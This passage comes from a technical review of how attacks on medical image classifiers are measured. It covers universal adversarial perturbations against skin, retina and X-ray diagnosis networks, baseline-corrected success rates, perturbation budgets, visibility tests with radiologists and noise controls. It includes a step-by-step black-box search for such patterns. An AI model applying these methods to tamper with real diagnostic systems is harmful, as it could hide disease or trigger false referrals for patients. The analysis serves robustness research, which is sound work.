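| DenseNet 121 | 92.1 (65.2) | 41.8 (25.3) | 94.8 (51.9) | 90.5 (13.4) | 88.1 (24.7) | 92.0 (48.1) |
| DenseNet 169 | 92.9 (65.8) | 41.7 (25.0) | 95.7 (52.0) | 92.9 (12.2) | 92.7 (24.2) | 93.1 (48.0) |

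Hirano and colleagues summarise these results as success rates above 85% regardless of architecture, and then list exceptions. The nine exceptions among the 42 rates are two for melanoma on the VGG networks and all seven for the normal retina.

Correcting for the baseline lowers the success rate most for moles. On Inception V3, the success rates are almost the same for moles (93.3%) and melanoma (94.4%), but the minimum conversion rate is (93.3 − 65.6)/(100 − 65.6), or about 81%, for moles and (94.4 − 12.2)/(100 − 12.2), or about 94%, for melanoma. On VGG16, the correction reduces the rate from 89.6% to 63% for moles and from 40.4% to 35% for melanoma. VGG16 labelled about 850 lesions as something other than a mole under the random control, and the attack increased the number labelled as moles by a net total of about 540.

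The same calculation for every cell gives these minimum conversion rates, in per cent:

| Network | Skin: mole | Retina: normal | X-ray: normal | Skin: melanoma | Retina: abnormal vessels | X-ray: pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 87.3 |
| VGG16 | 63.3 | 9.4 | 91.2 | 35.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| VGG19 | 69.9 | 20.6 | 95.0 | 61.2 | 96.7 | 90.7 |
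| ResNet50 | 93.7 | 79.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 98.0 | 91.0 |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 88.5 |
| DenseNet 121 | 77.3 | 22.1 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| DenseNet 169 | 79.2 | 22.3 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 86.7 |

Now 17 of the 42 figures are below 85%, but most of the attacks were still very effective. On the X-rays, where half of the raw success rate is baseline, the patterns converted at least about 85% of the available images on every network and in both directions.

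These are lower bounds, and for moles they could be well below the true rates. If 10% of the images that Inception V3 already classified as moles had left that class during the attack, the conversion rate would have been over 99% instead of 81%. A loss that large seems unlikely, because the pattern pushes images towards the target class, but the success rate alone can't rule it out. The bound is much tighter for melanoma on VGG16, where the baseline is low enough that the conversion rate must be between 35% and 44%, whatever happened to the images already classified as melanoma.

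The retinal results are the most lopsided. On VGG16, patterns of the same size converted at least 97% of the available scans to "abnormal vessels" but perhaps only 9% to "normal". On four of the seven networks, an attacker could therefore make almost any scan trigger an urgent referral but could cancel few referrals. The dominant labels of non-targeted attacks may partly explain this, since non-targeted patterns also sent most retinal scans to "abnormal vessels" on Inception V3. But on ResNet50 they sent most scans to diabetic swelling instead, and targeted attacks towards abnormal vessels worked just as well there.

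In their abstract, Hirano and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depended very little on the architecture. The X-ray results agree with that, but the melanoma and normal retina results do not. Minimum conversion rates ranged from 35% to 97% for melanoma and from 9% to 80% for the normal retina. The type of budget also mattered for melanoma. On Inception V3, the success rate fell from about 95% to about 75% when the budget limited the change to any single pixel value instead of the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

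### Choosing which images to count

Instead of correcting for the baseline afterwards, researchers can leave some images out from the start. Weng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both exclude images whose true class is the target. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, of adversarial examples, also exclude images that the classifier assigns to the target class by mistake. The options differ in what they would report if the attacker did nothing:

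| Images counted | Rate with no attack |
|---|---|
| All test images | the baseline rate b |
| Images whose true class is not the target | the share of them that the classifier wrongly assigns to the target |
| Images that the classifier does not assign to the target | zero |
| Images that neither belong to the target class nor have its label | zero |

The third row is the denominator of the conversion rate c.

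Excluding images whose true class is the target is enough on ImageNet, where mistakes are spread over 999 wrong labels, but not quite enough for skin lesions. Under the random control, Inception ResNet V2 labelled about 485 images as melanoma, but the test set contains only 335 melanomas. It therefore mislabelled at least 150 other lesions as melanoma, so an attack targeting melanoma would start with a success rate of at least 5.6% on non-melanoma lesions.

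The last two rows differ in how they treat the classifier's misses. Suppose the classifier calls a melanoma a mole, and the attack changes the label to "melanoma". The conversion rate counts this as a success, although the diagnosis is now correct. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave such images out, so every success they count is a new mistake in favour of the attacker's target class. For a diagnostic classifier, this seems the most informative of the four choices. However, it requires the labels of individual images before and after the attack, whereas anyone can calculate the bound on c from two published percentages.

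Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that for accurate classifiers the excluded mistakes are usually negligible. They worked with 10 to 30 classes and computed a separate perturbation for each image. For non-targeted attacks, they count only images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, for the same reason.

Outside medicine, success rates are still commonly calculated by dividing by all the inputs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which studies networks that recognise a wireless device from its signal, divides by all the signals for targeted attacks. Its non-targeted rate counts every signal the network mislabels after the attack, so the network's existing errors also count as successes.

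*SoK* (2024), a survey of adversarial attacks on image classifiers, warns that the usual success rate "can be deceiving" because it gives higher scores to attacks on models that already perform poorly. It proposes measuring the success rate on unperturbed images, b, as a lower bound and scoring an attack with success rate R by R² − b². The score is negative if the attack does worse than leaving the images alone.

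For Inception V3, this score is 0.44 with moles as the target and 0.88 with melanoma. It shows the difference that is not visible in the raw rates, but the numbers are hard to interpret because they are not shares of anything. The baseline, which the attacker can't change, also lowers the score. A perfect attack with moles as the target would score 0.57, well below the 0.88 for an imperfect attack with melanoma as the target. A perfect attack would have a conversion rate of 100% with either target.

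### Testing on images the attacker has not used

A pattern may depend on peculiarities of the images used to compute it, so a fair test needs held-out images, which were not used in the computation. In their ImageNet experiments, Hirano and Takemoto measured the success rate on both kinds of image. Across three networks, three target classes and two sizes, the success rate on the held-out images was never more than 1.2 percentage points lower. For example, with "golf ball" as the target on VGG-16 and a norm ratio of 6%, it was 58.0% on the attacker's images and 57.6% on the held-out images.

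Testing on held-out images from the same collection shows only that the pattern works on more images of the same kind. In their pathology experiments, Wang and colleagues also tested the pattern on a second collection of tissue images, with six tumour classes that they had not used to compute it. Accuracy fell by about 20%, much less than the UNI2-h classifier lost on new images from the original collection.

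When the held-out images have a different class composition, the raw rates can mislead. The COVID-19 experiments show how, with the smaller network and a norm ratio of 1%:

| Target class | Training images: success rate (control) | Test images: success rate (control) | Training images: minimum conversion | Test images: minimum conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.1% (60.5%) | 78.4% (46.3%) | 70% | 60% |
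| Pneumonia | 76.7% (37.5%) | 71.4% (41.6%) | 63% | 51% |
| COVID-19 | 68.1% (1.9%) | 74.0% (12.1%) | 67% | 70% |

The COVID-19 pattern's raw success rate was 6 points higher on new images than on the images used to compute it. The correction removes about half of that difference, and the rest could easily be due to chance in a test set of 231 images. For pneumonia, the correction widens a gap of 5 points to 12.

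That 12-point gap could come from the different mix of classes in the two sets, so it doesn't prove that the pattern had fitted the training images too closely. X-rays of COVID-19 patients make up about a quarter of the test images that an attack has to convert to "pneumonia", but only 2% of the corresponding training images. If they are harder to convert than normal X-rays, the conversion rate will be lower on the test set even if the pattern works equally well on new images of each class.

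### Rates for single classes and single targets

COVID-19 images were indeed harder to push into the target class at that perturbation size. Hirano and colleagues show this with a confusion matrix in which each row gives the percentages of one true class that receive each predicted label, so a small class is as visible as a large one. With a per-pixel budget at a norm ratio of 1% and "normal" as the target, the smaller network's success rate on the test images was 64.9%, compared with 45.9% for the random control. The minimum conversion rate is therefore 35%, averaged over the COVID-19 and other pneumonia images. In the matrix, about half of the other pneumonia images became "normal", while almost all the COVID-19 images kept their correct label.

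Despite its success rate of nearly two thirds, this pattern would have been almost useless to an attacker trying to hide COVID-19 infections. Doubling the norm ratio to 2% moved almost all the COVID-19 images into the target class.

The overall rate can be just as misleading for skin lesions. R is the average of the entries in the target column of the matrix, weighted by the size of each true class, and moles make up two thirds of the weight. With moles as the target, the 93.3% success rate on Inception V3 leaves about 202 images outside the target class. If all 202 were among the 335 melanomas, the model would have labelled only 133 melanomas, or 40%, as moles. On VGG16, the 89.6% success rate guarantees only that at least 6% of the melanomas were labelled as moles. These are extreme cases, and the true shares are probably much higher. Still, the share of melanomas labelled as moles is what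 matters to a patient with skin cancer, and it has to come from the melanoma row of the matrix. To keep large classes from dominating, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define the risk for a target class as an average that gives every other class equal weight.

Averaging over target classes hides how much the success rate differs between targets. The mean success rate for the two retinal targets is 65% on both VGG16 and DenseNet 121, but the individual rates are 32.4% and 97.7% on VGG16 and 41.8% and 88.1% on DenseNet 121. A hospital has to plan for the target that an attacker can reach most easily, and the average badly understates that risk on both networks.

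Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much distortion each target class required for a 90% success rate, using images of vegetable seeds, images of food and AI-generated pictures, at four resolutions. The hardest target class required 1.4 to 1.9 times the average mean squared error across all target classes. No pair of starting class and target class proved infeasible in practice.

A success rate pooled across several models also depends on which models are included. Liu and Lao report that the answer changed in 66.4% of 6,615 pairs. A third of all the pairs came from BLIP-2, which never changed its answer, while the other three models changed theirs in at least 99% of their pairs.

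## What makes a perturbation small

Every success rate above holds for a particular perturbation budget. Budgets given as percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the choice of norm and on how bright the images are. Hirano and colleagues used norm ratios of 2% for skin lesions and chest X-rays and 6% for retinal scans, but in grey levels out of 255, the retinal patterns were slightly smaller than the skin patterns.

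### Two ways to measure size

Suppose a pattern v changes the n values in an image by v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. Its Euclidean norm, often written L2, is

‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²),

and its maximum norm, often written L∞, is the largest change to any single value:

‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|.

Four greyscale pixels are enough to show the difference:

| Pattern | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 5 |
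| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The first two patterns have the same Euclidean norm, but the second has twice the maximum norm. The first and third have the same maximum norm but different Euclidean norms. So a random control that matches an attack in one norm can still differ from it in the other.

In a full-size image, the same Euclidean budget can allow very different changes. The budget for the skin photographs was about 1,713, so an attacker could change all 268,203 values by 3.3 levels each or turn 15 pixels from black to white.

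### From norm ratios to grey levels

Multiplying a Euclidean norm ratio by the average norm of an image and dividing by √n, where n is the number of values in the image, gives the typical change per value. This is a root mean square, so some values change by more and others by less. The average norm of a skin photograph is 85,662, and 2% of that is 1,713. Dividing 1,713 by √268,203, or about 518, gives 3.3 levels.

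For the other two medical datasets, the answer depends on the number of colour channels. Hirano and colleagues describe the retinal scans and X-rays as greyscale, but don't say whether each pixel entered the network as one value or three. With one value per pixel, the average norm of the X-rays implies a typical brightness of 136. With three, it implies 79. One value seems more likely, since much of a chest X-ray is fairly light, but the table gives both:

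| Images | Average Euclidean norm | Norm ratio | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 85,662 | 2% | 3.3 levels |
| Retinal scans | 15,077 | 6% | 3.0 levels (1.7 with three channels) |
| Chest X-rays | 40,738 | 2% | 2.7 levels (1.6 with three channels) |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,381 | 5% | 6.7 levels |
| ImageNet | 50,135 | 6% | 7.7 levels |
| ImageNet | 50,135 | 8% | 10.3 levels |

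The retinal percentage is high because the scans are dark, so their average norm is small and a given change is a larger share of it. Hirano and colleagues write that non-targeted attacks needed slightly larger perturbations on retinal scans (6%) than on the other two datasets (4%). In grey levels, however, the retinal perturbations were the smallest, at 3.0 levels against 6.6 for skin and 5.4 for X-rays. Assuming three channels doesn't change that order.

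The medical attacks also changed each value by less than half as much as the ImageNet attacks did. This comparison is imperfect too, because the medical images have more pixels, so an attacker can succeed with a smaller change to each one.

Ratios based on the maximum norm are much easier to compare across datasets, because almost every image has a pixel value near 255. The average maximum norm was 237 for skin photographs and 253 for both retinal scans and X-rays. A 2% ratio therefore allows a change of 4.7 levels for skin photographs and 5.1 for the other two.

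A perturbation's size as a percentage of the image's Euclidean norm can't be compared with its size as a percentage of the maximum norm. On retinal scans, 6% of the maximum norm allows every pixel value to change by 15 levels, about five times the typical change at 6% of the Euclidean norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the first universal perturbations to a Euclidean norm of 2,000 or a maximum norm of 10, against average image norms of about 50,000 and 250. Both limits are 4%, but on a 224 by 224 colour image the first allows a typical change of about 5 levels and the second allows 10.

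A budget that allows larger typical changes does not always give a stronger attack. In the melanoma attack on Inception V3, the maximum-norm budget gave a lower success rate than the Euclidean budget, although it allowed every value to change by up to 4.7 levels and the typical change under the Euclidean budget was 3.3 levels. One possible reason is that a Euclidean budget lets the attacker make large changes where the classifier is most sensitive and small ones elsewhere. The two versions of the attack also take different kinds of steps, which could explain part of the gap.

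### Why one budget is not enough

Success rates can change sharply with the perturbation budget, so a rate measured at one budget may not hold at a slightly different one. When Hirano and Takemoto raised the typical change on ImageNet from 7.7 to 10.3 levels, the lowest success rates roughly doubled.

Plotting each attack's success rate across a range of perturbation budgets makes comparisons fairer. Two attacks may both reach 95% at a large budget, even though one already reaches 90% at a quarter of that budget. Readers can use the curves to compare the budgets the attacks need for the same success rate.

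The success rate does not always rise with perturbation size. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that detects faint discs in CT images of a plastic test object. They computed a separate, non-targeted perturbation for each image and measured its size on rescaled brightness values. The success rate against the network's confidence score rose to about 75% at sizes between 0.002 and 0.05, then fell sharply above 0.2, where the images were badly distorted. After adversarial retraining, the success rate peaked at about 60% near 0.1 but was almost zero for sizes up to 0.01, so a test at 0.01 alone would have made the retrained network look nearly immune.

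The curve also depends on how researchers obtain the pattern at each size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one pattern at a Euclidean norm of 2,000 and scaled it up and down. Hirano and Takemoto instead adjusted the budget and step length and computed new patterns. A pattern computed for a small budget may do better at that size than a larger one scaled down, so scaling can understate how well small perturbations work.

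### Clipping

An 8-bit image can only store values from 0 to 255, so if adding the pattern takes a value outside that range, the value has to be clipped to the nearest limit. Suppose four dark pixels have brightness (0, 0, 3, 40) and the pattern is (−5, 5, −5, 5). The sum is (−5, 5, −2, 45), which clipping turns into (0, 5, 0, 45). The actual change is (0, 5, −3, 5), and its Euclidean norm is 7.7, compared with 10 for the original pattern.

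Pixels can't be darker than black or brighter than white, so clipping removes a pattern's decreases on black areas and its increases on white areas. If the pattern has equally many increases and decreases of the same size, clipping on a completely black area reduces its Euclidean norm by about 29%. Clipping should therefore shrink a pattern more on retinal scans than on skin photographs, which are much brighter.

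Clipping pixel values to the valid range never makes a change larger, so the pattern stays within its budget. But clipping also makes one fixed pattern change each image differently, and the budget is only an upper limit on that change. Hirano and colleagues' formula for the success rate uses the sum x + v without clipping. An attacker who has to save the result as an image file can't avoid clipping, and compression or resizing may alter the pattern further.

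### Can people see the patterns?

Hirano and colleagues call their patterns "almost imperceptible" based on their own viewing of example images, which they printed so that readers could judge for themselves. They report no test with doctors or other observers. In earlier work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the norms of their patterns well below those of the images to make the patterns "quasi-imperceptible". They also supported their claim with example images, in this case twelve photographs.

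Newer work on universal perturbations also describes larger patterns as imperceptible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, the journal version of their 2025 preprint, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 20 levels, and many values reached that limit. They call the changes visually imperceptible and show three types of tissue before and after the attack, but they write that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" on a second collection of tissue images. They also found that higher limits made the attack stronger and easier to see.

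A pattern's norm doesn't determine whether people will notice it. The patterns (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, −5, 5, −5) are the same size by both norms, but the first makes an area slightly brighter and the second adds a fine texture. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a small distance between two images does not make the altered one a plausible X-ray, because attacks computed from gradients can add grainy patterns unrelated to anatomy or the scanner. In their examples, the one-step gradient attack left conspicuous noise across the whole X-ray.

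Several studies have asked clinicians to spot altered medical images, but none of those described here used universal perturbations. The most detailed is Zhou, Zuley and colleagues' *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). They trained generator networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms with cancer. After these changes, a diagnostic network misclassified 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly.

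Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and marked each one as real, not real or unsure. Afterwards they studied 100 altered mammograms, each next to the original and an image of the difference between them, and repeated the test on 440 new images. The table shows the results before and after this training:

| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images identified | Real images recognised |
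|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Zhou and colleagues report that radiologists identified 29% to 71% of the altered images in the first test. Just as an attack's success rate needs a baseline, that range needs to be compared with how often the radiologists mistook real images for altered ones. Reader 2 identified more altered images than Reader 3 in both tests, but also mistrusted far more real ones. Only Reader 3 clearly improved after training. Reader 2 then identified 14 percentage points more of the altered images but recognised 16 points fewer of the real ones, so the training seems to have made this reader more suspicious of images in general rather than better at telling them apart.

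Other tests also altered the anatomy. In the 2018 study *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, three radiologists judged 30 modified and 30 original mammograms. In *CT-GAN* (2019), radiologists diagnosed CT scans in which a network had inserted or removed cancers. When asked afterwards, one reported some noise where a cancer had been removed, and the others reported nothing abnormal. These results have little bearing on a universal perturbation, which leaves the anatomy alone and adds the same faint pattern to every image.

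The closest test used noise, though it was computed separately for each image. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) showed a doctor three pieces of kidney tumour images at 50 attack strengths. The doctor, who was not told the strengths, marked whether noise was visible. The estimated threshold was 0.19 for noise computed on a convolutional network and 0.13 for a vision transformer. If these are fractions of the full brightness range, as is usual, they correspond to about 48 and 33 levels on a 0–255 scale.

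That threshold is far above the typical change of about 3 levels in the medical universal perturbations, so it is plausible that a doctor would miss them. But the threshold is very rough because it comes from one doctor and three pieces of stained tissue, and noise may be easier to see on the smooth areas of an X-ray. The damaging attacks in this study were much weaker, with strengths from 0.00025 to 0.0015. On the same assumption, even the strongest of these changed each value by less than half a level, which rounding to whole levels would erase.

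Some studies test whether an attack changes a clinician's diagnosis. This doesn't establish whether the perturbation is visible, because a clinician could notice that something is wrong with the picture and still keep the same diagnosis. In *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a pathologist labelled clean and perturbed versions of 20 tissue images without knowing the original labels. Pal and colleagues had a clinician assess X-rays they had individually altered with an image generator. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in a test for one lung condition, and for 73.8% in a test covering many diseases. The attack may not account for all of the changed interpretations, since clinicians sometimes read the same X-ray differently on two occasions.

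A doctor may catch an attack without seeing the perturbation. Zhou and colleagues point out that the added noise leaves the diagnostic content of the image unchanged, so an expert who looks at the image may notice that the classifier's answer doesn't fit it. This protection depends on someone looking at the image and trusting their own reading over the classifier's.

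## Random perturbations as a control

Each random control in the tables above adds a random pattern as large as the attack to the same test images and measures the share that the classifier then assigns to the target class. For a Euclidean budget ξ, the pattern is a point drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius ξ in n dimensions, where n is the number of values in an image. A program can produce one by drawing n numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling the list to length ξ, which gives a pattern that looks like faint television static.

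In the two-pixel example, the computed pattern, of length 3, raised every score by 15 and increased the number of images labelled "pneumonia" from one to two out of four. A random pattern of the same length changes the scores by anything from −15 to 15, depending on its direction. About 32% of directions add the same extra image as the attack, giving a success rate of 50%. Another 36% change no labels, which leaves the rate at 25%, and the remaining 32% remove the label from the one image that originally had it, which reduces the rate to 0%. The average is 25%, the same as the baseline. Nearly a third of random patterns do as well as the computed one because there are only two pixels. In an image with hundreds of thousands of values, geometry makes it practically impossible for a random pattern to do as well.

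If an attack beats the control, neither the frequency of the target class nor the damage that any noise of that size would do can explain its success. This damage can be considerable. In the COVID-19 experiments, Hirano and colleagues added random noise with a norm ratio of 2% to 13,569 training X-rays. The smaller network then gave at least 1,500 of them a false COVID-19 label, and the larger one at least 2,300. A researcher who compared the attack only with the baseline rate would have attributed most of these false labels to the attack.

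The same comparison works for fooling rates. On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed about 85% of predictions with a universal pattern of Euclidean norm 2,000, but only 10% with random patterns of the same norm. One can also compare the norms that give the same rate. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (Radji, 2022), a student replication, found that a computed pattern changed 40% of VGG-11's predictions at a norm of 2,000, while a random one needed a norm of 10,000 to change as many.

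Beating random noise doesn't show that the attack would beat other kinds of pattern. The noise changes each pixel independently, whereas computed patterns often have visible stripes or blobs. If a classifier reacts to any stripes of that strength, an attack could beat the noise by a wide margin even if its optimisation contributed little.

### A black-box search that often failed to beat noise

The control matters most in a study whose attack often did no better. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, attacked three of the networks that Hirano and colleagues had trained for each diagnostic task, but without using weights or gradients. The attacker sees only the scores that the classifier returns. The search adapts an earlier image-specific method called SimBA:

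1. Set v to zero.
2. Pick a smooth wave pattern at random. The waves come from the discrete cosine transform, which writes any image as a sum of waves, and the search uses only the lowest 28 of the 299 frequencies in each direction.
3. Add the wave to v with a strength of 0.5, project the result back into the budget, and add up the scores for the target class over all the attacker's images.
4. Keep the step if the sum has risen. Otherwise try subtracting the wave, and keep that step if it raises the sum. If neither works, leave v as it was.
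5. Repeat until every image is in the target class or the search has made 5,000 rounds.

This test accepts a step if it raises the target score over all the images, even slightly, whereas the test in Hirano and Takemoto's iterative method depends on the label of a single image. Because every image is used, a full run on 1,000 images takes at least five million queries.

Since a black-box attacker would not have the training data, Koga and Takemoto computed the patterns from part of the test set: 1,000 skin photographs, 800 retinal scans (200 per class) and 200 X-rays (100 per class). They measured success on the remaining 2,015, 2,560 and 340 images. The budget for skin and X-rays was a Euclidean norm ratio of 4%, twice the ratio in the earlier gradient attack. For retinal scans it was 8% of the maximum norm, which allows each value to change by 20 levels. The table gives the targeted success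 rates in per cent, with the random controls in brackets:

| Network | Skin: mole | Retina: normal | X-ray: normal | Skin: melanoma | Retina: abnormal vessels | X-ray: pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 63.8 (64.8) | 27.3 (27.2) | 67.1 (54.4) | 60.9 (10.4) | 92.2 (25.2) | 91.8 (45.9) |
| ResNet50 | 76.0 (66.6) | 28.6 (28.3) | 53.8 (57.6) | 81.2 (10.6) | 93.5 (24.8) | 97.6 (42.4) |
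| VGG16 | 80.0 (72.4) | 25.1 (26.5) | 97.4 (51.5) | 79.0 (7.7) | 97.9 (24.6) | 97.1 (48.5) |

In five of the 18 cases, the attack did no better than noise: moles on Inception V3, normal X-rays on ResNet50, and the normal retina on all three networks. On Inception V3, the raw success rates for moles and melanoma differ by only three percentage points, but the attack on melanoma converted at least 56% of the available images, while the attack on moles did no better than noise.

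All nine attacks towards a serious finding worked. Of the nine towards a harmless finding, only the one targeting normal X-rays on VGG16 came close to doing as well. Three others also beat the random-perturbation control, with raw success rates of 67.1%, 76.0% and 80.0%, but each has a minimum conversion rate of about 28%.

Koga and Takemoto blame the failures on the limited information available to a black-box attacker, and possibly on unbalanced classes. If most skin images already have high scores for "mole", the search can raise those scores only slightly. Class imbalance might explain the failure with moles, but the other four failures involved retinal scans and X-rays, whose classes were balanced.

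The non-targeted attacks suggest another possible explanation, which is that smooth waves may tend to push these images towards disease labels. That would make "normal" hard to reach for a search that can only add waves. In the non-targeted attacks, the search kept a step if it lowered the summed scores of the original labels, without favouring any class. It still sent most X-rays to "pneumonia" on all three networks. Most retinal scans went to "abnormal vessels" on ResNet50 and VGG16, and to that class or diabetic swelling on Inception V3. However, this explanation is incomplete because it doesn't fit the 97.4% for normal X-rays on VGG16.

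The non-targeted fooling rates, again in per cent with controls in brackets, were as follows:

| Images and type of budget | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, Euclidean norm | 78.8 (13.6) | 71.9 (11.1) | 76.6 (5.3) |
| Skin, maximum norm | 65.6 (10.2) | 33.9 (8.6) | 38.9 (3.6) |
| Retina, Euclidean norm | 31.7 (1.6) | 5.5 (1.3) | 40.9 (0.7) |
| Retina, maximum norm | 44.9 (3.3) | 69.3 (4.3) | 75.1 (2.0) |
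| X-ray, Euclidean norm | 41.8 (2.1) | 51.5 (5.9) | 50.0 (1.8) |
| X-ray, maximum norm | 44.1 (2.6) | 50.9 (6.2) | 50.0 (2.4) |

All 18 rates are above their controls, although the 5.5% rate on ResNet50 would be of little use to an attacker. The X-ray rates stay near 50% because the classifiers put nearly every image into just one of two equal-sized classes. In a further test on skin images, patterns computed from 100 photographs had fooling rates above 50% on Inception V3 and VGG16 and about 30% on ResNet50. With 500 photographs, all three rates were above 60%.

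The journal version, *Simple Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Koga and Takemoto, 2022), gives the same figures as the preprint in both tables. It adds that the step strength and frequency cut-off came from a grid search, and that the random seed hardly affected the fooling rate. The seed check covers only the non-targeted attack on Inception V3 with skin images, so it can't show whether a failed targeted search would have succeeded on a second try. Both abstracts report high success rates of 40% to 90%, but only the preprint's adds that some of the patterns had relatively low ones.

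### Matching the noise to the attack

A control should match the attack in everything except the optimisation. Random noise with the same maximum norm may still be a poor match, and the retinal experiments show one reason. The patterns with a given maximum norm ξ form the surface of a cube. A pattern drawn uniformly from that surface has one value at the limit and the others spread evenly between −ξ and ξ, so its root-mean-square value is about ξ/√3, or 0.58ξ. An optimised pattern can have nearly all its values at the limit, which makes its Euclidean norm about 1.7 times as large.

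Wang and colleagues used this kind of noise in their 2025 pathology experiments, drawing each value uniformly between −20 and 20 levels. They describe the noise as having the same intensity as the attack, but their computed pattern had sharp peaks at exactly −20 and 20, so it was probably considerably stronger by Euclidean norm. The mismatch is unlikely to change their conclusion, since the noise had a negligible effect on all seven models and the attack cut one model's accuracy to 12.3%. It could matter in experiments where the noise and the attack have more similar effects.

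In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) raised or lowered every image value by the full perturbation limit, choosing the sign at random. This noise has the same maximum and Euclidean norms as an attack pattern with every value at the limit.

Even when both norms match, the noise can differ from the attack in smoothness. Random noise spreads its squared norm evenly, on average, over all frequencies. Koga and Takemoto searched a band of 28 by 28 frequencies, which is 784 of the 89,401 frequencies in an image of 299 by 299 pixels. On average, that band contains less than 1% of the noise's squared norm, or about 9% of its norm. Under a Euclidean budget, their attack pattern lies entirely within the band, so the control was only about a tenth as strong as the attack at the frequencies the attack uses.

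A better control for this attack would give the same 784 waves random weights and rescale the sum to the budget. Koga and Takemoto report no such control. On Inception V3, their pattern had a 60.9% success rate for melanoma, against 10.4% for static of equal norm, but this comparison doesn't show how often a random smooth pattern would produce a melanoma label.

### Structured noise and other controls

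Several other controls can narrow down why an attack works. Each shares some properties with the attack, so if the attack still does better than the control, those properties can't fully explain its success.

| Control | What it shares with the attack | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Random point on the sphere | Euclidean norm | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Hirano and colleagues, Koga and Takemoto |
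| Random signs at the limit | both norms, if the attack has every value at the limit | Co and colleagues |
| Random stripes or swirls | maximum norm and a visible structure | Co and colleagues |
| The attack pattern with its pixels shuffled | every value, but not their arrangement | none of these studies |
| A pattern computed for one image | norm and use of the model | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |
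| A pattern computed for another target class | norm, model and training images | none of these studies |
| A pattern computed on another network | norm and method | Hirano and colleagues, Radji |

The stripes and swirls are procedural noise, which graphics programs generate from a few parameters to imitate natural textures. Co and colleagues tested two kinds, with parameters drawn at random and no use of the model. Gabor noise consists of bands, often running in one direction, and their version of Perlin noise has winding ones. They added 1,000 patterns of each kind, and 10,000 random-sign patterns, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 16 levels. Inception v3 mislabelled 22.3% of the photographs with nothing added. The table shows the share it mislabelled under the weakest, median and strongest pattern of each kind:

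| Noise | Weakest | Median | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

A follow-up, *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), measured how often perturbations limited to 12 levels changed a model's predictions. The median Gabor pattern changed 55.5% of predictions for VGG-19, 46.8% for ResNet-50 and 34.9% for Inception v3. The medians for random signs were 21.0%, 25.8% and 13.2%, respectively. A non-targeted attack that changed half of VGG-19's predictions would therefore far outperform random signs but still do worse than the median Gabor pattern.

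Stripe width also matters. In the 2018 experiments, wider stripes were associated with higher error rates on every network. The correlation was at least 0.52 and reached 0.90 on an adversarially trained network. A structured control with much finer or coarser stripes than the attack could be misleadingly weak.

Structured noise is less competitive with targeted attacks on ImageNet, because it spreads images across many wrong labels. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label applied to at most 9% of the images. But the strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3 made the model label 37.8% of the images it fooled as "window screen", which is about 23% of all the images. An attack targeting "window screen" with a 25% success rate would far exceed a baseline of 0.1%, but would only slightly exceed that pattern. Perlin noise often produced the labels "brain coral", "maze" or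 "shower curtain".

Medical classifiers with two to seven classes have far fewer labels to assign to an image, so a random texture is more likely to produce a high rate for one class. None of the medical studies above tested procedural noise on diagnostic classifiers.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal pattern for CaffeNet with other non-random patterns: a perturbation computed for a single image, the sum of the perturbations computed for many separate images, and the mean of the images. They scaled each to a range of norms, and all had much lower fooling rates than the universal pattern at comparable norms. Neither using the model's gradients nor summing many image-specific perturbations is therefore enough by itself to match the universal pattern.

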